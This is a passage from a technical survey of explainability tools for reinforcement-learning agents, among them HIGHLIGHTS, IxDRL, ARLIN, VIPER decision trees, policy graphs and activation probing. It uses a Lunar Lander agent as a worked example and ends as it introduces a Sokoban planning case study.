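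A Q-function trained to output a single value for each action can't be split into separate types of reward afterwards. If a DQN's value for firing the main engine is 3 points higher than its value for firing no engine, the difference could equally be a gain of 5 minus a penalty of 2, or a gain of 40 minus a penalty of 37. Reward decomposition therefore normally needs an environment that reports each type of reward, a network with separate outputs and a changed training procedure. A post-hoc toolkit can't change these choices because it is applied after the agent has been trained.

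Retraining can take fairly little compute. Towers and colleagues trained new networks to imitate finished Atari agents and then continue learning, which took around seven hours per run on one graphics processor. In one set of runs, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, and 13% higher in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The higher scores suggest that the new agents do not play exactly like the old ones, so an explanation of a new agent's choices may not hold for the agent that the user wanted to explain.

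Another option is to leave the policy alone and measure what follows from each action in the simulator. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, do this for an agent that controls two pumps in a system of four water tanks. A language model rewrites the reward function so that it returns its components separately. The tool then simulates the future from a given state and action, and adds up each component over time. This splits the expected return by both type and time without retraining:

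$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t,k} \,\Big|\, s, a, \pi\Bigr]$$

where *k* is the reward component.

Simulation shows what the policy's choices lead to, which can differ from what the agent expected. For the HRA agent that kept walking into a wall, a simulation would show that it never collected the gold. Only the agent's own separate Q-values show that it chose that move because it wrongly expected to collect the gold. This matters less for a PPO lander, which doesn't use Q-values to choose actions.

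TalkToAgent covers more kinds of explanation than EARL. Users ask questions in ordinary language, and a language model selects a tool for feature importance, expected outcomes or counterfactuals. GPT-4.1 selected the right tool 96.7% of the time, but this figure does not measure whether the explanations were correct. TalkToAgent does not explain the whole policy, which Kim and colleagues leave for future work.

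The tool's counterfactuals are alternative courses of action, not altered states. A user can hold a different action for a chosen period, ask for more cautious or more aggressive behaviour, or have a language model write a simple rule-based controller to compare with the agent. The tool makes behaviour more cautious by smoothing the sequence of actions. Smoothing works for pump voltages but not for the lander's four discrete actions.

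For the lander, firing the right engine for ten or twenty frames gives a clearer comparison than firing it for one. If the agent fires it for a single frame and then returns to its usual policy, it will probably correct the difference almost immediately, and the two returns will be nearly the same. The owner would need to restore the state, add code that reports each part of the reward, and average over several random seeds. An automated check can easily confirm that the parts add up to the original simulator's reward at every step.

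## Finding where a policy is weak or uncertain

The lander's owner has to choose which engine burn to look at before explaining it, and a thousand descents contain hundreds of thousands of frames. Sorting the recorded descents by total reward and watching the worst ten finds crashes, but it doesn't show which moment decided the outcome, whether a crash was predictable from the agent's own estimates, or which successful descents nearly failed. HIGHLIGHTS picks out short clips of important moments. ARLIN groups similar states and averages the agent's numbers over each group, and IxDRL scores every frame on up to seven measures.

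### Clips of the most important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, call a state important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of future reward. They measure this by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

When a DQN lander is high above the pad, its four Q-values might be 140, 139, 138 and 137, a gap of 3 between the highest and lowest. When it is close to the ground and falling fast, they might be 60, 58, 55 and −70, a gap of 130.

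In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm selected the five most important moments from 50 of the agent's games. Each became a clip of 40 consecutive states, including the ten after the important one. Once the summary was full, a new state was added only if it was more important than the least important one, which it replaced. Since the most important states often look alike, they also built HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

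The HIGHLIGHTS experiments used clips of three *Ms. Pac-Man* agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched clips of two agents, chose one to play on their behalf and earned a bonus if they picked the better one. Among 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose correctly much more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident.

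Ranking agents is a different task from finding an agent's weaknesses, and an agent may handle its most important states perfectly. In a small Pacman game, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found the largest gaps where Pacman was right next to the food and would probably need little guidance. Similarly, the lander's five clips might all show well-timed final burns.

The gap also depends heavily on the worst action, which a trained agent may never consider. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. For the lander near the ground, that gap is only 2. Both gaps are informative, since one action would be disastrous and the other three are nearly equal, but they will produce quite different rankings.

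A more basic problem, which Amir and Amir acknowledge, is that HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values. If the agent is poorly trained, these may not reflect the danger of a state, and the summary then omits the clip that would have exposed the weakness. An owner with two versions of the lander can partly avoid this by looking for states where the versions choose different actions, as *I Don't Think So* (2021) does, but this won't find an error both versions share. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it in a user study of written policy summaries.

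### Showing the bad moments as well

IxDRL's predecessor, InterestingnessXRL, chooses clips in several other ways. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) describes how to find states the agent visits often or rarely, states where it spreads its choices over many actions or sticks to one, and local peaks and troughs in the value function. The method also extracts likely sequences from a trough to a peak, which show how the agent gets out of difficulty. The software counts visits to each state, so it suits agents with a small table of states but not the lander, whose readings are continuous.

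They tested it on the game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent played well. Another saw cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of moves. A third, trained with a 10,000-point penalty for dying in the river, never entered it and so never reached the far side. The analysis covered 77 people, each of whom judged all three agents from six of eleven kinds of summary.

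No kind of summary gave an accurate picture of every agent. Clips of troughs or uncertain moments made the good agent look worse than it was, and clips of only favourable moments also misled viewers. A mixture of frequent and infrequent states generally worked better. Viewers were least confident with the summary that included one clip of every type, and they often misjudged the agents from it, perhaps because half its clips showed rare or uncertain moments.

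Sequeira and Gervasio judged viewers' opinions about where an agent needed practice by comparing them with the places where it died. This measure is flawed because it can miss weaknesses in situations the agent avoids. The agent that feared water never died in the river, yet Sequeira and Gervasio say jumping onto the logs was its greatest difficulty. A viewer who gave that answer would have been counted as wrong. Similarly, a lander that avoids a difficult manoeuvre would have no crashes there to count.

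### ARLIN and its lander

ARLIN analyses groups of recorded states to find weaknesses in a policy. It first plots the states using t-SNE, which draws data with many dimensions in two dimensions and tends to keep near neighbours close together. The user can colour the points by time step, chosen action or the probability of the most likely action.

The second analysis clusters states by the recorded quantities the user selects, using either K-Means or MeanShift. With K-Means, the user sets the number of clusters, and the algorithm repeatedly assigns each state to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its states. MeanShift shifts a search window towards dense regions of the data, and the number of clusters depends on the window's width. For each cluster, ARLIN then plots the average reward, the average expected return and the average confidence, where confidence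 is the probability of the policy's most probable action.

Tapley and colleagues applied this to a PPO agent in Lunar Lander and interpreted several of the clusters.

| Cluster | Part of the descent | Averages | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Start | Low confidence; lower expected return than cluster 20 | A harder starting position |
| 9 | Middle | High confidence; low reward; expected return near 0 | A late correction |
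| 23 | End | Low expected return; low reward | An expected failure |
| 24 | End | High expected return; low reward | An unexpected failure |

They then looked at example images from three of the clusters. In cluster 9 the craft was moving left to get between the landing flags. In cluster 23 it hit the ground hard. In cluster 24 it drifted off the screen, which ended the run with neither a landing nor a crash.

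Cluster 24 is the most useful finding because the value function did not predict the failure, so a monitor that alerts an operator when expected return falls would miss it. An engineer could instead add a limit on horizontal position, or train the agent on more descents that begin near the edge.

Example images are weak evidence, though, because they show only that a cluster contains such states, not that most of its states are like that. The owner could easily check cluster 24 by counting how many of its runs ended off-screen, using the final horizontal positions in the log.

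Tapley and colleagues' reading of cluster 9 rests partly on a shakier inference, that an expected return near 0 suggests the descent is almost over. But a craft about to land safely has yet to receive the 100-point landing bonus, so its expected return should be close to 100. An average near 0 could equally mean that the agent expects a crash about as often as a landing. The recorded step numbers would show whether these states occur late in the episode.

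Low confidence is also ambiguous. According to Tapley and colleagues, it may come from limited training, a difficult situation, or one where the action makes no difference. Only the first two are weaknesses. When a lander is high above the pad, its policy may have low confidence about which engine to fire because there is plenty of time to correct a mistake.

The third analysis connects the clusters in a graph called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). Each node is a cluster, and each arrow is a move from one cluster to another under a given action. Counting moves in the log gives an estimate of their probabilities:

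$$\hat P(j \mid i, a) = \frac{n(i,a,j)}{\sum_{k} n(i,a,k)}$$

Here *n*(*i*, *a*, *j*) is the number of times the agent took action *a* in cluster *i* and arrived in cluster *j*. ARLIN can display every route into a failure cluster or only the most probable moves, which helps a user find where successful and failed descents separate.

A route in this graph may not exist in the simulator. If some descents go from cluster 5 to 9 and others from 9 to 24, the graph contains a path from 5 to 24 even if no craft ever took it. This could happen if the craft that reach 9 from 5 are all slow and only fast craft go on to 24. Before acting on a route, the owner should search the log for a single descent that followed the whole route.

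### Seven measures for every frame

IxDRL keeps each frame separate and gives it a score between −1 and 1 on every measure the agent's data allow. Sequeira and Gervasio define the measures as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{value:}\quad & 2\bar V(s_t) - 1 \\
\text{confidence:}\quad & 1 + \frac{2}{\log n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\log \pi(a \mid s_t) \\
\text{goal conduciveness:}\quad & \sin\Bigl(\arctan\bigl(100\,\tfrac{d}{dt}\bar V(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr) \\
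\text{incongruity:}\quad & \frac{r_t + \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})}{\text{range of rewards}} \\
\text{riskiness:}\quad & 2(\pi_1 - \pi_2) - 1 \\
\text{stochasticity:}\quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_a \bigl(1 - 4\,\lvert D_a - 0.5\rvert\bigr) \\
\text{familiarity:}\quad & 1 - \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d(\hat s^{\,i}, \hat s^{\,j})
\end{aligned}$$

Value is the agent's estimate V, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in the whole recording becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1 (V̄ is the same estimate on a scale from 0 to 1). One disastrous descent can therefore shift the scores of all the others. Sequeira and Gervasio want the measures to work while the agent is running, so a user would have to take the lowest and highest estimates from an earlier recording.

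Confidence falls from 1, when the policy puts all its probability on one action, to −1, when it gives all *n* actions equal probability.

Goal conduciveness measures how fast the value estimate V is rising or falling. If the lander's value estimates range over 400 points, a loss of 4 points per frame gives −0.71 and a loss of 20 gives −0.98, so the measure hardly distinguishes a bad frame from a catastrophic one.

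Incongruity compares what the agent predicted with what happened. Suppose the agent predicts that the lander will earn 100 more points, but it leaves the screen and receives a penalty of 100. The difference is −200, and if rewards range from −100 to 100, the score is −1. A user could find failures like those in ARLIN's cluster 24 without clustering, by searching final frames for strongly negative incongruity.

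The riskiness formula above is for policy-gradient agents, where π₁ and π₂ are the two largest action probabilities. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that it may reveal an action that is much less desirable than the rest. The formula can't do that with four actions, because it uses only the two largest probabilities. The probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 give the same score as 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, although only the first set includes such an action.

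Stochasticity can be computed only for an agent that predicts a distribution of returns for each action, and *D* measures how spread out that distribution is. The score peaks at an intermediate *D* and falls to −1 at both extremes, when the agent predicts a single certain return (*D* = 0) and when it splits its prediction equally between the lowest and highest possible returns (*D* = 1). A lander equally likely to crash or land perfectly could therefore look as predictable as one certain to land.

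Familiarity needs *K* models that each predict the next state. If their predictions are far apart under the distance *d*, the agent has probably seen little of that part of the environment. A standard PPO lander lacks the data for familiarity and stochasticity, so only the other five measures are available for it.

### When measures of certainty disagree

Suppose the lander's policy gives one engine a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three actions 0.1. The sum in the confidence formula is

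$$0.7\ln 0.7 + 3 \times 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.940$$

Dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives −0.678, so confidence is 1 − 2 × 0.678 = −0.36. Riskiness is 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) − 1 = 0.2. The policy looks rather unsure when measured by confidence, but the riskiness calculation shows that it has a clear favourite. The table adds a second state, in which the policy is split between two engines and rules out all other actions.

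| Action probabilities | ARLIN's confidence | IxDRL's confidence | IxDRL's riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.01 | −0.80 |

IxDRL's confidence is higher in the second state, while ARLIN's confidence and IxDRL's riskiness are both higher in the first. An owner who asks for the least confident frames will therefore get different ones from the two toolkits. The three formulas measure different things. ARLIN's confidence is the probability the policy gives its most likely action, riskiness measures how far that action leads the second most likely, and IxDRL's confidence reflects how many actions still have a realistic chance of being chosen. The sign means little in either IxDRL measure because zero is only the middle of the scale, so it is safer to compare frames on one measure than to read −0.36 as "unsure".

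### What IxDRL found in three tasks

Sequeira and Gervasio trained one agent for each of three tasks, deliberately stopping short of the best possible performance, and recorded 1,000 runs of each agent.

The first was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves forward by turning three joints. The agent's training method provided the data needed for all seven measures. The agent performed very well, with an average reward of 3,415 and a standard deviation of only 105, yet its average confidence was −0.8. Confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. This is good evidence that low confidence can be harmless and doesn't always indicate a weakness in the policy.

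In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the agent's scores varied widely, with an average of 110 and a standard deviation of 143. Each run ended when the agent lost a life. Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each measure over a run, then grouped runs with similar averages using hierarchical clustering, which starts with each run in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups.

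| Cluster | Runs | Average lives left | Average score in the run | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 451 | 3.5 | 12 | 248 |
| 1 | 226 | 3.7 | 318 | 2,879 |
| 2 | 70 | 1 | 359 | 740 |
| 3 | 190 | 0.3 | 29 | 332 |
| 4 | 63 | 2 | 37 | 166 |

In cluster 2, the agent cleared both sides of the wall so that the ball bounced along the top and destroyed bricks from above. In cluster 3, few bricks remained and the agent lost its last lives before it could hit them. Cluster 3 points to a weakness, and the clustering found it without access to scores or lives. However, the clusters differed mainly in value and stochasticity, so the other four measures available for *Breakout* may have contributed little. Averaging also hides brief errors, since a fatal 20-step mistake makes up only 0.7% of the average over a 2,879-step run.

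The third agent commanded a small army in *StarCraft II*. It destroyed the enemy's command centre in 36% of runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest. To find out what influenced each measure, Sequeira and Gervasio described every frame by 529 readable features, such as the health of each force. They trained a separate model to predict each measure from these features and used SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The agent's value estimate depended most on its distance from the enemy, the health of both forces and whether it was attacking the command centre.

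They also applied SHAP to frames with unusual scores. In one run, the agent's confidence in commanding its attack aircraft dropped suddenly from its usual high level around step 85. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command centre while the ground units attacked enemy troops, and SHAP attributed the drop to the same events. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the aircraft had to help the ground units. They may well be right, but the 529 features include the agent's own orders, so SHAP is partly explaining the agent's uncertainty by what it decided to do.

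SHAP here explains the added prediction models, not the agent's network. Sequeira and Gervasio set aside the models for goal conduciveness and incongruity because those models predicted poorly. The accuracy of the rest may be overstated, because the test frames were chosen at random, and neighbouring frames from the same run are nearly identical. Testing on whole runs held out from training would be stricter. The IxDRL experiments did not involve users.

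### Testing a suspected weakness

After finding a suspicious cluster or a run of frames where the policy has low confidence, the policy's owner still has to rule out errors introduced by the plot, the choice of clusters, the network's own estimates and the recording.

The t-SNE plot is the easiest part to misread. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cautions that the sizes and relative positions of clusters on such a plot may not match the original data. The lander's crashes could appear far from its safe landings on the plot but be close to them in the data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly read such distances literally despite published guidance against it. The visible groups are not fully reliable either, and *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE failed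 to show clusters that were in the data. To check the plot, the owner can compare each state's nearest neighbours on it with its nearest neighbours in the recorded data, and redraw the plot with other settings. ARLIN computes its clusters from the recorded quantities, so a distorted plot need not affect the cluster averages.

The choice of how many clusters to use is partly subjective. For *Breakout*, 14 clusters scored best on a standard measure of separation, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose 5 as a better balance between the number of clusters and their sizes. With 14, some of the groups in the table would have split. To test a cluster such as ARLIN's cluster 24, the owner can repeat the analysis with different numbers of clusters and random seeds and count how often its states stay together. If they often end up in different clusters, the "unexpected failure" may be an average of several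 unrelated events.

A confident network can also be wrong. The value function is fairly simple to test against the rewards in the log. If it predicted about 80 points in 200 recorded states and the lander then earned an average of 35, its estimates for those states are about 45 points too high on average. The comparison must use discounted rewards. If the agent sampled its actions in training, it should also sample them in the recorded episodes, because PPO's value function estimates the return of that sampling policy.

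Action probabilities are harder to test because the log doesn't show what another action would have led to. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by experiment. They restore a state, replace the agent's next *n* actions with random ones, let the agent resume, and measure the average loss:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

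*R* is the discounted reward from step *t* onwards, and π′ is the policy with the random actions inserted. They compared this loss with the gap between the largest and smallest Q-values (or log probabilities, for agents without Q-values), a quick estimate much like the one in HIGHLIGHTS. On the Atari games *Pong* and *Beamrider*, the relationship was weak and noisy. In one *Pong* test, the loss did not rise steadily with the gap, apparently because the network underestimated the importance of some situations. That agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, so excellent play does not guarantee that this estimate will identify an agent's critical moments.

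The quick estimate was still useful after calibration. Grushin and colleagues used the measured losses to calculate a safety margin for each state, which is the number of random actions the agent can probably take before losing more than a chosen amount. For one *Beamrider* agent, 47% of losses occurred in the 5% of states with the smallest margins. A lander's owner could do the same with a few hundred restored states. Grushin and colleagues save time by stopping each simulation early, at about 299 steps for γ = 0.99 and an error of 5%, but this assumes that rewards are spread evenly over time. The lander's largest rewards come at the end, so its simulations should run until the episode ends.

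These checks cannot find a failure that is missing from the recording. If the lander fails once in a thousand descents, a recording of 1,000 descents has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000. With the 50 games HIGHLIGHTS used, a failure that occurs in 1% of games would be missed 61% of the time. These figures assume every run is different. In IxDRL's *Breakout* recording, all 70 runs in cluster 2 had the same score and length, as did all 63 in cluster 4, so 133 of the 1,000 runs appear to be two runs repeated.

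Running more descents helps, but it helps more to make them deliberately difficult, which the owner can do by starting the lander with a stronger push, a steeper tilt or wind. Choosing states carefully also makes better use of simulation time. Most frames in Grushin and colleagues' games had very small gaps, so the team sampled evenly across the range of gaps to cover the rare critical states. They added a second sample that kept the natural proportions of large and small gaps, because the many frames with small gaps would include any dangerous state that the network wrongly rates as harmless.

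## Describing a policy's decision rules and internal computation

A set of failed descents shows when the lander crashes, but not what rule the policy was following. The policy's owner can look for a rule by fitting a readable model, such as a decision tree or a graph, to the policy's choices, but that model may arrive at the same actions by a different rule. The owner can also study the network's hidden units. These are part of the policy itself, but it takes experiments to find out what they represent and whether the policy uses that information.

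### Training a decision tree to imitate the policy

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one input with a threshold, and every path through it ends in an action. For the lander, one path might be "if vertical velocity is below −0.4, height is below 0.7 and angle is below 0.4, fire the main engine". The simplest way to get a tree is to fit it to recorded observations and the actions the policy took. However, these data cover only the policy's own descents, so if the tree flies the craft and makes a small mistake, it reaches unfamiliar states, where it is likely to make larger mistakes.

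Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER. It lets each tree act, then labels the states the tree reaches with the original policy's choices:

1. Run the original policy for several episodes and save each state with the action the policy takes there.
2. Weight each saved state by how much reward the worst action would cost.
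3. Draw a new training set from the saved states, with probability proportional to these weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree in the environment and save the states it reaches, each labelled with the action the original policy would have taken.
5. Add these to the earlier data and repeat from step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

The weight in step 2 is

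$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

HIGHLIGHTS uses essentially the same gap to choose clips. The earlier state high above the pad had a gap of 3 and the one near the ground had a gap of 130, so VIPER is about 43 times as likely to draw the second. For a PPO agent, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q. The weight is then largest in states where the policy almost rules out some action, which may not be the states where that action is most dangerous.

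VIPER builds on an older method, DAGGER, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues give an example where this fails. In a task limited to 30 steps, the best policy earns 30 points. One imitator disagrees with it on a single step and earns nothing, while another disagrees on 29 steps and earns more than 29 points. DAGGER ranks the first imitator higher because it makes fewer mistakes, but VIPER's measure reverses that ranking.

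The second imitator is the better controller, but it would be useless as an explanation of the policy's actions. Bastani and colleagues wanted a good controller because they planned to prove safety properties of the tree and use it in place of the network. VIPER's trees are usually less extreme, but the weighting has the same effect on a smaller scale. For example, a lander's tree may match the policy near the ground but differ from it at the top of the screen, where mistakes do little harm.

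### Tree size and agreement with the policy

The number of nodes (tests plus final actions) that VIPER needed varied enormously between tasks.

| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified *Pong* | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari *Pong* | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

On Atari *Pong*, DAGGER needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score of 21, while VIPER needed 769. VIPER's tree needed only 127 nodes to score 20.

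A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person can always trace the tests that led a deep tree to an action, but can't work through the whole tree unaided. A large tree is therefore more useful for explaining single decisions than for describing the policy. The same paper lists VIPER among methods that work only with discrete actions, although the half-cheetah tree outputs continuous ones. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

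Trees also get large because each test uses only one input. Suppose the lander's network fires the main engine whenever the craft is less than 0.8 seconds from the ground at its current speed. On a chart of height against speed, a sloping line separates firing from not firing, and the tree must approximate it with many small steps. If the owner added time to impact as a ninth input, a single test might replace dozens. The tree would be much easier to read, but it would not show that the network calculates time to impact.

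Bastani and colleagues report how much reward their decision trees earn, but not how often the trees choose the same action as the network they imitate. A tree and a network can earn equal reward while choosing very different actions. The cart-pole tree makes a single test, and the network's decisions seem unlikely to amount to the same test. In Atari *Pong*, even the inputs differ, because the network receives images and the tree receives a few numbers, such as the ball's position.

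A verification program found that the simplified *Pong* tree could make the paddle oscillate and miss if the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case, though Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures. A developer who saw the tree's fault and tried to correct it in the network would have been fixing a problem the network didn't have. A tree is good evidence about the network only where the two agree, and measuring that agreement (fidelity) requires a separate test.

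### Policy graphs

A tree gives the action for each state but not what follows from it. A policy graph includes both. The user first defines predicates, which are simple statements about a state, such as "the craft is low". A function called a discretiser turns each recorded observation into the set of predicates that hold, and each distinct set becomes a node. An edge from node *v* to node *v′* carries an action *a* and the fraction of visits to *v* in which the agent took that action and arrived in *v′*:

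$$P(v', a \mid v) = \frac{n(v,a,v')}{n(v)}$$

The fractions on the edges leaving a node add up to 1. ARLIN's cluster graph has a similar structure, but its nodes come from a clustering algorithm and have no ready-made descriptions. A policy graph needs only recorded states and actions, so an outsider can build one for an agent whose network and reward function are secret.

pgeon is a Python library for building such graphs. Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024), in *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour*, describe its main features. It can run an agent in a Gymnasium environment or read a CSV file of recorded runs, draw the graph, and create a new agent that acts by looking up its current node. It also answers three questions:

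- *What will you do in these states?* pgeon averages the action probabilities of the matching nodes, giving more weight to nodes the agent visits often.
- *When do you take this action?* It lists the nodes in which the action is the most common choice.
- *Why did you not take this action here?* It looks for similar nodes in which the action is the most common choice, then lists the predicates that differ.

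The package is available through PyPI (*pgeon / pgeon-xai*), but its interface differs between versions. In the instructions for version 1.0.1 (*pgeon / pgeon-xai*), the user passes the environment and discretiser to a single `PolicyGraph` object. The instructions in HPAI-BSC's *pgeon / pgeon-xai*, a copy of the project's GitHub page, use separate objects for the agent, the graph and the procedure that builds it. Code written for one interface is unlikely to run on the other without changes.

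The owner could start with two predicates for the lander, "low" (height below 0.7) and "fast" (vertical velocity below −0.4). The table shows a graph that might result, with invented frequencies.

| From | Action | To | Fraction of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, slow | No engine | High, slow | 0.90 |
| High, slow | No engine | High, fast | 0.10 |
| High, fast | Main engine | High, fast | 0.85 |
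| High, fast | Main engine | High, slow | 0.05 |
| High, fast | Main engine | Low, fast | 0.10 |
| Low, fast | Main engine | Low, fast | 0.64 |
| Low, fast | Main engine | Low, slow | 0.16 |
| Low, fast | Right engine | Low, fast | 0.16 |
| Low, fast | Right engine | Crashed | 0.04 |
| Low, slow | No engine | Low, slow | 0.90 |
| Low, slow | No engine | Landed | 0.09 |
| Low, slow | No engine | Low, fast | 0.01 |

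The agent lets the craft fall until it is fast, then brakes. The graph also gives the chance of landing. When a low, fast craft leaves its node, it slows down in 80% of cases and crashes in the other 20%. A low, slow craft lands in 90% of cases and speeds up again in 10%. The probabilities of eventually landing are therefore

$$L_{slow} = 0.9 + 0.1\,L_{fast} \qquad L_{fast} = 0.8\,L_{slow}$$

which gives about 98% for the slow craft and 78% for the fast one. As with ARLIN's graph, this assumes that a craft's history before it reached the node makes no difference.

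*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilities like these to describe an agent's goals. The user proposes a "desire", usually an action to perform in certain nodes. The agent's "intention" in any node is the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire. The user treats the intention as real if it is above a chosen threshold. With landing as the desire and a threshold of 0.8, only the slow lander counts as intending to land. At 0.7 the fast one does too, so the user can explain more of the agent's behaviour but will be wrong more often.

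Users can refute a guess about what an agent is trying to do with this method. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues applied it to Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. In one kitchen, a PPO agent often added onions to the pot but never delivered soup when it had the chance, so a user would have to reject the guess that it intended to deliver soup. Confirming a goal is harder. A lander that never fires an engine still reaches the ground every time because of gravity, so by this definition it has a strong intention to reach the ground.

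### How predicates limit what a graph can show

In the lander's graph, the agent appears to choose at random when the craft is low and fast, firing the main engine 80% of the time and the right engine 20%. Adding a third predicate, "steep" (tilted by more than 0.4 radians), might split that node in two and reveal a rule that the first two predicates could not express. The agent would always fire the main engine when the craft is fairly level and the right engine when it is steep, and all the crashes would occur in the steep node.

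The new predicate also lets pgeon answer why the agent did not fire the right engine: the tilt was not steep. This answer comes from comparing groups of recorded states. Nobody has tested whether changing the tilt alone makes the network switch engines, so the real cause could be something that often accompanies a steep tilt, such as fast rotation.

Every additional yes-or-no predicate can double the number of nodes, leaving fewer observations for each. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domenech i Vila, Gnatyshak et al., 2024) uses ten predicates for Overcooked-AI and builds each graph from 1,500 games. Most of the predicates have several possible values, so there are 37,324,800 possible nodes. When the graph-based agent reaches a node missing from the graph, it uses one that differs in a single predicate, or acts at random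 if there is none.

They compared four sets of predicates with increasing detail about the other player. The extra detail was unnecessary in most kitchens. But in a kitchen where the players are in separate halves and must pass ingredients across a counter, the graph-based agent scored well only if the predicates included its partner's position. The smallest set produced the graph that assigned the highest probability to the original agent's behaviour, since a graph with fewer nodes has less to predict, so a user can't choose predicates by that measure alone.

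A graph-based agent can also perform as well as the original while behaving differently. In an earlier cart-pole experiment, which Domenech i Vila and colleagues summarise, the original DQN agent succeeded in 78.65% of runs and the graph-based agent in 78.16%. Yet the correlation between the two agents' average cart movements was only 0.26, and for the pole's motion 0.55. In two of the Overcooked kitchens, a graph-based agent that always took the most common action consistently outscored the agent it imitated. The higher scores show that the graph left out some of what the original agent did, although they would be welcome in a replacement.

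*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents CAPS, a method that doesn't rely on predicates to define the graph's nodes. CAPS first clusters up to 500 recorded steps by state, action and the agent's value estimate, then uses predicates only to describe the clusters. A missing predicate therefore makes the description less informative but doesn't merge any nodes.

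The descriptions vary in quality. One describes a cart-pole cluster as having an upright pole and a cart that is on the left or in the middle and moving left or right, which rules out very little. The graph for Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, is much clearer. It shows that the agent rocks the car to build momentum, stops accelerating high on the left slope, and lets the momentum carry the car up the other side.

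### Recording, probing and changing activations

Neither a tree nor a graph can show whether the lander's network keeps track of the time left before impact. The owner can investigate this by recording a hidden layer's activations over many descents and training a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen label, or concept, from the activations. A linear probe calculates a score for each class *k* from the activations *g* and predicts the class with the highest score:

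$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

For the lander, the label could be whether the craft will touch the ground within the next 20 frames, which is easy to work out from the log. As with IxDRL's prediction models, the owner should test the probe on whole descents held out from training.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the layer. A layer with 64 units can easily preserve all eight of the lander's inputs, so a probe may recover the horizontal position even if the policy ignores it. One precaution is to train a second probe directly on the inputs. If it does equally well, the hidden layer probably hasn't added anything. A powerful enough probe could also learn to calculate the concept instead of reading it from the layer.

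To find out whether the policy uses the information, the owner has to change it. The simplest intervention adds the probe's vector for a class to the activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The rest of the network then runs on *g′*. If the vector stands for "about to touch the ground" and the lander is high up, a policy that relies on this concept should brake too early. If its behavior doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the policy never uses, or the network may store the concept in several places and the intervention changed only one.

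### A case study: planning in Sokoban agents

The most thorough use of these techniques on a reinforcement-learning agent concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, an agent that plays the game very well and solves more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move. It seems to plan ahead, although it has no built-in model of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether it does plan or has only learned good habits.

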